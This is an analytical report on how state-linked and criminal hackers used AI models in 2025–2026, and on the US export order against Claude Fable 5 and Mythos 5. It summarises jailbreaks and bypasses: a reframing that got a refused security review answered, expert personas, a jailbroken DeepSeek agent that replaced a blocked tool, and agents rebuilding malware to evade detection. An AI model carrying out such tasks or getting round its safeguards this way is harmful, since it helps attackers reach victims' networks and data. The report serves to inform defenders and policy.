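Many security specialists were unimpressed by Anthropic's report, mainly because it contained no indicators of compromise. These are traces of an attack, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers or the digital fingerprints of their files, which other organisations can search for in their own networks. Without such indicators, as Murray explains, defenders could not tell from the report whether the same hackers had attacked them too. A specialist who writes as djnn complained that little of the report was verifiable, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. The report also did not name the hacking tools. A month earlier, the security company Volexity had published indicators with its report on a China-linked group that it believed was using language models.

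Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had agreements with it, and did not want to make them public. Graham said the recipients included other leading AI developers. This answers the complaint only in part, because a small chemical company without an agreement would learn nothing unless Anthropic recognised it as a victim and told it. Independent researchers also cannot check Anthropic's account.

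Even a full list of indicators would not have let outsiders test the main claim, because a server address shows where an attack came from, not how much of it a model carried out. To test that, they would need records of what the operators asked and what Claude did. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* recounts that Dan Tentler, co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, asked for such logs. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but wanted to see prompts, code samples and failures. Without them, she wrote, "We still don’t know which tasks were truly accelerated by AI". There are good reasons not to publish a working method for misusing Claude, but Anthropic could probably have released more about the failures without helping anyone misuse it.

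Others questioned Anthropic's motives. According to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, the security researcher Daniel Card called the affair "a marketing stunt". Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Anthropic has an interest in the subject, and Graham used his testimony to argue for limits on chip exports to China. But Meta also had an interest in open models, and a motive to exaggerate is not evidence that Anthropic made anything up. Its report also included facts that were awkward for the company, such as how the hackers had deceived its model, and Graham repeated the main claims under oath. It seems reasonable to accept that the campaign happened broadly as described and to treat the percentages as rough estimates by an interested party.

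Anthropic seems to have taken the criticism of the missing indicators seriously. Its September 2026 report included them, and security experts largely applauded the report, according to *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026).

### What the group gained from Claude

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the techniques in the report were all "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". Anthropic does not dispute that they were ordinary. It attributes the heavy reliance on free tools to a shift in which hacking ability comes more from combining common resources than from inventing new ones, and Graham told Congress that the campaign produced no fundamentally new attack techniques. The two sides disagree about whether using familiar techniques with far fewer people is important.

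Anthropic returned to the question in June 2026 with *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, in which Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) compared 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking. They counted 30 ATT&CK techniques for GTG-1002, while the median account used 16 and some low-risk accounts used more than 30. They still gave GTG-1002 the maximum risk score of 100 because of how it had Claude chain the techniques together. Anthropic devised the score itself, so it cannot settle the argument with Beaumont. But Guru and colleagues make a fair point that ATT&CK had no entry for a model that runs a whole attack and decides what to do next. A list of known techniques would therefore look ordinary even if the way of running them was new.

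Anthropic describes a saving in labour. Graham's preliminary estimate was that Claude did the work of a ten-person team managed by one operator. This estimate is probably not independent of the figure that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. If people did 10% of the work, the total was ten times their share, and if they did 20%, it was only five times. Either saving would be large for a criminal gang. A state that can already hire ten hackers gains less from saving their wages than from freeing them for other work. That is still uplift, but it is different from gaining a new weapon.

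It is uncertain whether the group needed Claude for this. Graham wrote in his testimony that the hackers "had to use our systems" because US controls on chips had held back Chinese AI, but the campaign shows only that they chose Claude. He also expected that many of the models then available could soon carry out such an attack. CyberScoop notes that researchers at New York University had already automated large parts of a ransomware attack with a similar framework, built with a public version of ChatGPT. Anthropic has not published a test of the same framework with a different model, or with conventional automation and no model.

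In 2025 the framework was the hardest part to make, so only groups with good programmers could work this way. By September 2026, according to Anthropic, anyone could download public frameworks that reproduced much of it, and the method had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the security company Hunt.io found 13 servers in Hong Kong with logs of Chinese hackers using both Claude Code and the Chinese model DeepSeek. DeepSeek could evidently do some of the work, but the hackers still thought Claude was worth the trouble of getting.

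## What threat reports say about state-linked use of AI

The public record began in February 2024, when OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had cut off five hacking groups working for governments. Two had links to China and the others to Iran, North Korea and Russia, according to *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors*, an online summary of OpenAI's announcement. Microsoft gave its own account in *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024). OpenAI believed at the time that GPT-4, then its best model, gave hackers only limited help beyond what they could get from non-AI tools. In October 2025, it similarly saw no evidence that its models gave attackers new offensive capabilities, IT Brew (2025) reported.

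The 2026 reports describe more groups and more ambitious uses. Google published four (in February, May, September and November), and Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI published others. Each company has its own names for hacking groups. Microsoft uses "Sleet" for North Korean groups and "Blizzard" for Russian ones, while Google uses the prefix "UNC" for groups it has not yet fully identified.

### Target research and phishing

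Much of the reported activity is research that a salesperson or journalist might also do. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* (2026) describes several cases from Google's February report, which covers the last quarter of 2025. UNC2970, a North Korean group that poses as corporate recruiters to reach people at defence companies, used Google's Gemini model to profile valuable targets from public information. APT42, an Iranian group, searched for official email addresses and studied potential business partners to invent a believable reason for getting in touch. TEMP.Hex, a Chinese group also known as Mustang Panda, used Gemini and other AI tools to collect details about people in Pakistan and about separatist organisations in several countries. Google saw no attack that followed directly from this research, but TEMP.Hex soon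 included similar targets in Pakistan in a campaign.

Google found similar activity in September. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the China-linked group Basin Castle asked language models to profile high-value targets, write custom malware and draft lures, the messages that trick people into opening a file or giving up a password. Calanque Ion, which Google links to Iran, used Gemini and other models to research email addresses, write phishing lures and translate them into local languages. It also used AI to try to work out how certain software functions internally.

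North Korea's fake IT workers gain access to companies by getting hired. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) describes how the group Microsoft calls Jasper Sleet uses AI to get and keep remote jobs under false identities. The group has asked models for lists of names from a given culture and for the skills that job advertisements demand. It has used a face-swapping app to put its workers' faces into stolen identity documents and voice-changing software to disguise their accents in interviews. Once hired, the workers use AI to answer emails and write code, as many legitimate employees do. A developer could hardly train a model to refuse such requests without making it useless for office work.

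*Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a case with a weaker state link, which OpenAI named "Silver Lining Playbook". A small set of accounts, probably in China, asked ChatGPT about US officials and the locations of federal offices. They also had it draft emails from a supposed consulting firm, offering American officials and policy analysts well-paid advisory work. OpenAI thought the emails resembled a foreign intelligence service's approach to a possible recruit, but it did not attribute them to any such service. It could not tell whether the users had sent the emails, and it found no evidence that anyone had replied.

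### Coding and malware

The clearest report of a successful jailbreak by a state-linked group comes from Microsoft. It found that Coral Sleet, another North Korean group, had jailbroken a language model to create new payloads, the part of an attack that does the harm. Coral Sleet also used AI coding tools to write and rewrite malware, and AI agents to build fake company websites, set up servers and test the results. Microsoft does not name the jailbroken model or say how much the model improved the malware. In its view, AI generally speeds up the work of malware developers, who still make the main decisions.

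Other groups got useful code by asking for something that looked innocent. APT27, a China-linked group, used Gemini to speed up work on a program for managing a fleet of devices, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026). Google concluded that the program was probably for a relay network, which passes an attacker's traffic through other people's connections to hide its origin, partly because the program sent traffic through three intermediate devices and an ordinary privacy service typically uses one. If a classifier had processed only a few of the programming requests, there might have been no reason to block them.

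Russia-linked hackers have attacked Ukrainian organisations with two malware families, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, that contain large amounts of AI-written code whose only purpose is to make the programs look harmless. LONGSTREAM, for example, checks the computer's daylight saving setting in 32 places. Google inferred that the hackers had used AI from the code itself, including comments in CANFAIL that explain which blocks do nothing. Such traces can show that a model probably wrote the code, but not which model or whether anyone had to trick it.

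OpenAI's October 2025 report found that attackers were mostly adding AI to their existing tools rather than designing new methods around it, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). For example, alleged China-linked groups used AI to write phishing messages and debug malware aimed at Taiwan's semiconductor industry. Some espionage groups still seem to prefer using AI this way. The security company Bitdefender has described seven remote access tools made by SilkParasite, a group that targets Central Asian governments and that Bitdefender links to China with medium confidence. Lawfare contrasts SilkParasite, which uses AI in a supporting role, with the noisy 2025 campaign in which Claude did most of the hacking.

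### Finding flaws

AI might add more to an attack when it helps develop exploits, since a good new exploit can give attackers access to many networks at once. In its May report, Google Threat Intelligence Group says groups linked to China and North Korea are particularly interested in this work. The North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and check whether published demonstration exploits worked. Google judged that the resulting collection of exploits would have been impractical to manage without AI. That is a real gain, but defenders could already have fixed the flaws APT45 was working through.

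Two Chinese groups told a model to act as a security expert. UNC2814 did this with Gemini while looking for ways to take over TP-Link routers without a password. It also examined companies' file-transfer software. According to Infosecurity Magazine, APT31 used expert personas to automate the analysis of flaws and produce plans for testing American targets. Google counts UNC2814's prompts as attempted jailbreaks, but it has not shown that Gemini would have refused the same questions without the persona. Hackers have also experimented with a Claude Code plug-in containing lessons from over 85,000 real flaws. The plug-in makes the model more capable by helping it examine code as an experienced specialist would, and does not bypass its safeguards.

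Google did not report a zero-day from any of these state-linked projects. The reports that describe a zero-day are about criminals, an activist, and a team whose relation to the Chinese state is unclear.

### Agents in live intrusions

In 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a suspected China-linked hacker who asked Gemini for advice throughout an intrusion campaign, including on scouting, phishing, moving through the network and taking data out, but carried out the steps without handing them to the model. By May 2026, Google had seen another suspected China-linked attacker use AI agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The attacker used Hexstrike, which chose between scouting tools and kept a memory of what it had found, and Strix, which looked for flaws and tested them. Google did not name the underlying models or report whether the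 attacker got in.

The most detailed state-linked case after GTG-1002 comes from Anthropic's September report. A Russian espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 used Claude at every stage of its operations against more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Claude helped build target lists and run the phishing system. It also ran commands on victims' machines, collected passwords and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. A person still made each targeting decision, but scheduled jobs renewed stolen login tokens automatically.

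The group used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware. If they had, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer recognised it, then prepared it for use again. Normally, each time defenders learn to recognise a tool, attackers have to write a new one. Anthropic argues that automating this work shifts the burden back to defenders, "at least in theory".

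GTG-20006 stole email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office, and the software development kit for a drone's vision system. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. Anthropic considers the group's methods and targets consistent with Russian state espionage. Its attribution agrees with public reports that connect the group to Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft had described one of the group's methods, an attack through hotel Wi-Fi, in July, which partly corroborates Anthropic's account.

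Google's September report also describes a China-linked espionage group that built an automated pipeline for breaking into systems and for the work afterwards. According to Cybersecurity Dive, a tool called CC Switch let the group send requests to Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's Codex. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) describes another case from the report, in which hackers installed an open-weight model inside cloud systems they had already breached. Google suspects UNC6508, a China-linked group that has spied on medical and military researchers. The hackers got free computing power and avoided some of the monitoring they would have faced on a commercial AI service.

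Microsoft wrote in March that it had not yet seen hackers use agents at scale, partly because agents were unreliable. In most of the hacking operations in Anthropic's September report, AI carried out or coordinated the attack. Hackers probably did use agents more by then, but Anthropic picked unusual cases, so comparing the two reports may exaggerate the change.

### Criminal and unattributed cases

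Criminals had the first zero-day exploit that Google believes a hacker developed with AI, and they planned to use it against many victims at once. Google found it first and alerted the software's maker, and this may have prevented the attack. The flaw let an intruder who had a valid password skip the second login check, such as a code sent to a phone, in a popular tool for administering computer systems. Google has high confidence that AI helped, because the script contained textbook-style explanations and a severity score that the model had apparently made up. Google does not believe that the model was Gemini, and its account does not link the criminals to a government.

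According to Anthropic, a lone French-speaking activist used Claude to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, software that runs many websites, and used the exploit successfully on at least four sites. If one person can do this with a hosted model, a state-linked team presumably can too, but that is an inference, not a reported case.

GTG-10007's link to a state is harder to determine. Anthropic describes it as an espionage operation by Chinese speakers who probably live in Changsha. One of its automated workflows ran Claude on network appliance software and produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. In its own lab, the group also confirmed several unknown flaws in a major security product. It collected public material about foreign militaries that would interest a government. However, two members were undergraduates, and the group concentrated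 its hands-on break-ins on targets inside China, which is odd for a foreign intelligence operation. Anthropic does not claim that the state directed or paid the group. The facts would fit a contractor, a team hoping to sell exploits, or ambitious students.

In November, Google described what it believes is the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish. Its investigators named the system "exploit_agent". *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) explains that the system monitors widely used software for security patches, identifies the flaw from each patch, writes an exploit and launches it against systems that have not installed the patch. It combines leading models with models that run on the attackers' own machines. Google named no group or state. It inferred from comments in the code that the hackers spoke Russian, which is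 weak evidence of who employed them. Their apparent targets were French websites in media, entertainment and education, and one of their scripts removed other hackers' back doors. Both details seem to fit criminals at least as well as spies.

An attack on a European telecom company, also made public in November, definitely involved a jailbreak. The security company Malbear Labs found more than 70 session transcripts that the attacker had left on an open server. *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the transcripts came from an agent running on the Chinese model DeepSeek Flash with a very long jailbreak prompt, and that they contained no refusals. Over more than two weeks, the agent attacked the company and 13 organisations that used its data centre and cloud services. When security software blocked one of the agent's tools, the agent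 wrote a replacement. The operator mostly sent brief instructions in Chinese and checked on progress. Malbear thinks the operator is probably of Chinese origin but has not linked the attack to a state. The agent reported that it had reached millions of patient records, but Malbear has not said that it confirmed this with the victims.

### How many cases needed a jailbreak

The table below covers 16 state-linked cases from the companies' 2026 reports. "None" in the fourth column means the published account describes no bypass, not that the company has ruled one out.

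| Group and country | Model | Task | Bypass described | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT42, Iran | Probably Gemini | Email addresses and cover stories | None | Not reported |
| UNC2970, North Korea | Gemini | Profiles of targets | None | Not reported |
| TEMP.Hex, China | Gemini and others | Details about people in Pakistan | None | Similar targets in a later campaign |
| Basin Castle, China | Not named | Profiles, lures and malware | None | Not reported |
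| Calanque Ion, Iran | Gemini and others | Email addresses, lures, translation | None | Not reported |
| Jasper Sleet, North Korea | Not named | False identities and office work | None | Jobs at real companies |
| Coral Sleet, North Korea | Not named | Malware and fake company websites | Jailbreak | New malware |
| APT27, China | Gemini | Software for a relay network | None | Faster development |
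| Unnamed, Russia | Not named | Decoy code | None | Malware used against Ukrainian organisations |
| APT31, China | Probably Gemini | Analysis of flaws, test plans | Expert persona | Not reported |
| UNC2814, China | Gemini | Flaws in routers and other products | Expert persona | Not reported |
| APT45, North Korea | Not named | Checks of known flaws and exploits | None | Larger collection of exploits |
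| Unnamed, China (suspected) | Not named | Agents that scout and test for flaws | None | Not reported |
| Unnamed, China | Claude, Gemini or Codex | Automated break-in pipeline | None | Exploit scripts and lures |
| UNC6508, China (suspected) | Open-weight model | Not reported | No provider to get past | Free computing power, less monitoring |
| GTG-20006, Russia | Claude | Every stage | None | Data from government and defence bodies |

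Only one of the 16 accounts describes a jailbreak that clearly worked. Two more mention expert personas, and in one the hackers ran the model themselves. In most of the others, the task was probably too ordinary to trigger the safeguards. GTG-20006's requests, however, involved stealing passwords and running commands on victims' computers, which are plainly forbidden. Either the group disguised these requests in a way Anthropic has not described, or the safeguards failed to catch them. The difference matters to the argument about jailbreaks, because a developer can miss misuse even when nobody has found a special method of causing it. GTG-20006 used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, so its success, like that of GTG-1002, does not test Fable 5's safeguards.

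Some of these reports also use the word "jailbreak" for very mild prompts. In one of Microsoft's examples of a role-based jailbreak, a user claims to be a cybersecurity student and asks how a common type of server works. Most models would probably answer that question for anyone. Google noted in 2025 that hackers posed as students or researchers to get restricted information. Outsiders can't tell whether the pretence achieved anything without seeing the refusals that came before such prompts.

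Refusals do not always stop an operation. OpenAI's February report describes a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert propaganda campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. This case involved propaganda, but a hacking team with access to other models could also go ahead after a refusal.

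Planning accounts for 11 of the 16 cases if it means all the work before a break-in, as it does in the argument for restriction. Eight of those 11 concern targets or weak points, and three concern tools. Of the other five cases, one is mainly routine (Jasper Sleet's use of AI for job applications and office work), and four involve agents working in or against live targets. A count of individual requests would probably give different proportions. Google found that malicious users, like everyone else, mostly use language models for research and troubleshooting, and Microsoft found that most malicious use produces text, code or media.

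### What the companies can see

Each AI company sees mainly what happens on its own service. OpenAI noted in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that attackers increasingly appeared to use several models. If a group plans with ChatGPT, writes code with Claude and runs the attack with an open-weight model, OpenAI and Anthropic may each see only a fairly harmless fragment. Google has a wider view than most because it tracks misuse of Gemini and also investigates break-ins to victims' networks through its Mandiant unit, so it can report on malware written with models it does not run.

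Stolen accounts make detection even harder. For a month, the French-speaking activist worked only with API keys, the credentials that let software use a model, stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the activist's requests were mixed in with those of the keys' real owners. Criminals now sell such keys through brokers. Another criminal group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but Anthropic says every attempt failed. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that the Chinese propaganda accounts got past the company's country block with VPNs, services that hide a user's location.

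The record therefore probably over-represents groups that were careless or operated on a noticeably large scale. State-linked use is probably more common than the published cases suggest, but they don't show how much more common.

The companies also choose what to publish. Anthropic says its September cases are "the most notable and novel" it found, not typical ones. OpenAI had reported on more than 40 networks by October 2025, including ones that ran scams and propaganda. Its February and June 2026 reports describe no state-linked break-ins, which may reflect the subjects it picked more than what hackers were doing. All four companies have commercial reasons to publicise the threats they catch, and Google and Microsoft also sell protection against them. As with GTG-1002, the basic facts in these reports are probably more reliable than the claims about their importance.

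The reports are weakest on uplift. Anthropic tries to judge it by how much AI increased an operation's speed, scale and depth, but, as with GTG-1002, it has no published comparison to support its judgments. Google's figures on zero-days may indicate uplift. According to Otto, Google counted 22 exploited in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. But the count includes every kind of attacker, and some of the increase may be due to defenders using AI to detect more attacks.

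## The US order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

The US government issued its order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 went on general sale. At that point, nobody had publicly reported a state-linked group misusing Fable 5. The order arose from two separate concerns. Officials were reacting to a bypass that Amazon researchers had found, and they were also worried about who was getting Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards.

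### Why Anthropic held back Mythos Preview

Two months earlier, Anthropic had itself argued for restricting a model. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to put it on general sale, citing the model's "large increase in capabilities" in its system card. Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, but Anthropic explained that a model able to understand and change complex software can also find the flaws in it. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of zero-days in critical infrastructure. The programmer Willison noted in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026) that the serious flaws it found included some in every major operating system and web browser.

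Anthropic instead gave the model to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations look for and repair flaws in their own software before attackers find them. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that the programme began with 12 American technology and financial companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, and later added about 40 more software companies. It was meant to give the software industry time to prepare. That only helps while attackers lack a similar model, so the restriction was never likely to be permanent.

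The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that a small group in a private online forum got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release to vetted users. The breach made officials more nervous about adding users. They also seem to have feared that more users would compete for computing power with the National Security Agency (NSA), which was using the model.

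### From release to shutdown in three days

By June, Anthropic believed its safeguards were good enough for a public release. On 9 June it put Fable 5 on general sale and gave Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners. It warned that the safeguards would block some harmless requests at first. Early data showed that at least 95% of sessions never handed a request to an older model, according to Fortune (2026).

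Amazon found a bypass within two days and told Anthropic first. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a scheduled call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos because of the danger to the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and added that the hacking abilities of all the leading models worried him, including those of Anthropic's competitors.

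This account, which Herrera and Nolan got from two people familiar with Amazon, makes the warning sound almost accidental. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the new model. At least five other companies also contacted senior officials on Thursday evening or Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, which does not name them.

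A source at Anthropic said the government phoned at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The deadline passed, and at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposing export controls. Willison (2026), who was running a script to see when Fable 5 would stop answering, lost access at 9:59 p.m.

Lutnick's letter required a licence to supply either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. He cited the risk of use by foreign military intelligence, according to Reuters, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. Both accounts are probably accurate, since Lutnick named the kind of user he feared but apparently gave Anthropic no evidence that such a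 user had tried to gain access, or of how useful the bypass would be to one.

The shutdown also affected allied countries. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that others can unplug whatever they control. Japan's government increased its contacts with OpenAI and Google, according to The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos*.

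### What Amazon's researchers found

Fable 5 refused a request to review code for security problems but answered when the researchers described the work as a repair task. In one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

Amazon's paper is unpublished. The fullest outside account comes from Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security, created the Pentagon's first bug bounty and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department. Anthropic gave her the paper privately before the order, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They needed several manual steps to turn the model's answers into scripts for testing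 the repairs.

Moussouris concluded that this "is not a guardrail bypass". She argued that defenders need a model that can repair faulty code, explain why the repair matters and test that it works, and that removing this ability would make the model worse at defence. She expected many other models, including open-weight ones that US export controls cannot reach, to match Fable 5 and Mythos within months.

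Her first claim goes too far. If a model refuses a task but then does much the same task under another description, the user has bypassed a safeguard, even if their purpose is honest. Anthropic later called the technique a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. But she has a good case that the safeguard protected little of value to an attacker. Anthropic believed the technique only unlocked requests that were probably harmless and had been blocked as a safety margin.

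The demonstration code fits that description less well, since Anthropic lists exploit writing among the requests Fable 5 is supposed to block. In its statement on the night of the shutdown, the company mentioned only "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". It disclosed the demonstration on 30 June, along with its finding that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same code. That finding probably makes the demonstration unimportant in practice, but the first statement still left out the detail most likely to worry an official.

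The government reasoned that foreign adversaries could do whatever American researchers could. That reasoning is fairly strong here, because the bypass consisted of describing a task differently, which takes no rare skill, and a state-linked group could easily have come across it. The government's case is weak on what the group would have gained, because the Amazon researchers had shown the model repairing code and demonstrating one flaw, not carrying out an intrusion.

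### Whether Anthropic refused to fix it

The administration also objected to how Anthropic behaved. The day after the order, presidential adviser David Sacks wrote on X that officials had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks said Amodei declined and the government then "reluctantly" imposed the controls. He accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety, although the company had itself lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon.

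Other officials told a similar story in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), and people close to Anthropic contradicted them on several points.

| Point in dispute | Administration's account | Account of Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| The release | Anthropic knew someone could jailbreak the model and released it anyway | The government knew the release date and explicitly approved |
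| The warning | Officials talked to Anthropic for hours early on Friday | The government called at 1 p.m. with a 90-minute deadline and no details |
| The response | Anthropic said at first that it would do nothing, because the problem was not real | Anthropic did not refuse to resolve the problem |
| Earlier threats | Officials had already threatened export controls over a foreign organisation's access to Mythos | Anthropic ended that access without any such threat |

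Anthropic clearly did not withdraw the models by the deadline, since both were still running when the letter arrived. It is less clear whether it refused to repair them. Its repair, a new classifier, was not ready until the end of the month. Nobody could have trained and tested one in 90 minutes, so a demand to fix the bypass or withdraw the model was in practice a demand to withdraw it.

Anthropic resisted on the grounds that a general rule of recalling models over one narrow bypass would stop every leading developer from releasing anything. But it could have paused Fable 5 for a few days without accepting that rule, and a pause would probably have hurt it less than what followed. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it.

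The complaint that Anthropic knew about the risk is weaker. Anthropic had said openly at launch that people would find some jailbreaks, so if officials approved the release, as the company maintains, they did so knowing this. They were entitled to change their minds when they saw a real bypass, but the company had not hidden the risk from them.

Officials also accused Anthropic of failing to "honor" an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. The order gave federal agencies until August to set up a voluntary framework under which developers can show the government new models up to 30 days before release. It is hard to see what Anthropic could have breached ten days after the signing, unless officials meant an informal understanding.

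#### The evaluation behind the order

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department bureau in charge of export controls, defended the decision at a House hearing in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He said it was based on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department, which tests AI models. He confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the decision and said the law did not require them to.

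Kessler did not explain when CAISI made this evaluation or what it covered. If it covered Amazon's bypass, the government had only about a day to do it, between Jassy's call and the letter. If it covered the model's general ability to hack, the government probably had much of that information before the release, which makes the reported approval hard to understand. According to a summary by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, Politico reported that officials treated Amazon's findings as "proof" enough and called export controls a last resort. This suggests that Amazon's report determined the timing, though it doesn't rule out an evaluation.

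An official gave a different reason in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), saying the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. In another Axios report, an official said competing models posed no comparable threat because they had not reached the level of Mythos. Anthropic had made a similar argument in April, but about the software industry rather than the government. The government's reasoning would explain why officials singled out one company and expected the restriction to be short, but it does not fit well with Sacks's promise that a patch would be enough, because patching Fable 5 does not strengthen government networks.

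Members of Congress could not tell which reason had led to the order. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what facts and technical tests supported the supposed military intelligence risk, whether other models had the same ability, and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reports that the government had given no official explanation by then.

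### The suspected Chinese access to Mythos

On 13 June, Albergotti reported in Semafor, citing one person familiar with the matter, that the White House had acted "partly over suspicions that a China-linked group had accessed" Mythos. He could not establish which group it was, how it had gained access, or how the White House knew. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access when the two discussed the jailbreak and the export controls.

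Albergotti's report was about access to Mythos. He did not write that anyone in China had used the bypass Amazon found, although Nolan's article in Fortune the next day attributed that claim to Semafor. Such use would have been evidence that a state-linked group had jailbroken Fable 5, and no such evidence is public.

Later reports point to a company that Anthropic had given access to Mythos. The government had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that were to receive the model. Anthropic then told officials that about 50 more organisations had access. According to The Asia Business Daily, citing The Washington Post, Anthropic took several days to name them, and officials began to consider export controls during the delay. One of the organisations was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China.

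WIRED identified the company as SK Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. SK Telecom earned about $1.9 million in China in 2024 and employed seven people there. Officials were more concerned about its parent, SK Group, whose companies have large interests in Chinese semiconductors and energy. Yet SK hynix, a chipmaker in the same group, received Mythos at the same time, and Tom's Hardware mentions no objection to that. SK Telecom denied the suspicion, saying there was "no basis for considering our company to be linked with China", as quoted in The Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*.

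Both sides agree that the government raised concerns about a telecom company's access and that Anthropic ended that access before the June order. They disagree about whether officials had threatened export controls at that stage, and WIRED's account supports Anthropic. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) later connected its original report to this company, saying the American worry about partners with Chinese ties was reportedly about a telecom company in South Korea.

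The White House confirmed part of the story when it told Axios about a foreign entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. Nobody has publicly shown that this entity passed the model's answers to the Chinese government, or that a Chinese hacking group used Mythos. Semafor's first report may have been an early, imprecise description of the SK Telecom affair. It could also have referred to a separate incident that remains secret, but no later report supports this.

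The affair helps explain why the order covered Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5. Fear that some vetted partners might pass Mythos 5 on is a better reason to take it away from them than a bypass of Fable 5, since they already have a version with fewer safeguards and don't need to trick it. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* infers that the export controls were ready before Fable 5 came out and that Amazon's findings were the final trigger. The Post's earlier report that the NSA was pushing for emergency controls before the release supports this reading. Gizmodo also notes that the Post belongs to Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, and that the paper's account, which shifts some attention away from Amazon's tip, relies on anonymous sources.

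### Suspicions of retaliation

Many observers suspected that the order was punishment for an earlier quarrel. The Pentagon had wanted the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When they couldn't agree, the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which barred defence contractors from using its models in Pentagon work. Anthropic sued, and a court temporarily blocked the sanctions.

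EFF, a digital rights group that supported Anthropic in court, considers those sanctions unconstitutional retaliation and the export controls an escalation of the same campaign. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged this suspicion two days after the shutdown by boasting that his department had thrown Anthropic out three months earlier and adding, "Every passing day proves why that was the right move", according to Fortune (2026). Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had served briefly in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the move was "lawfare" against Anthropic or extreme caution about national security, but called it "simply cartoonish" either way.

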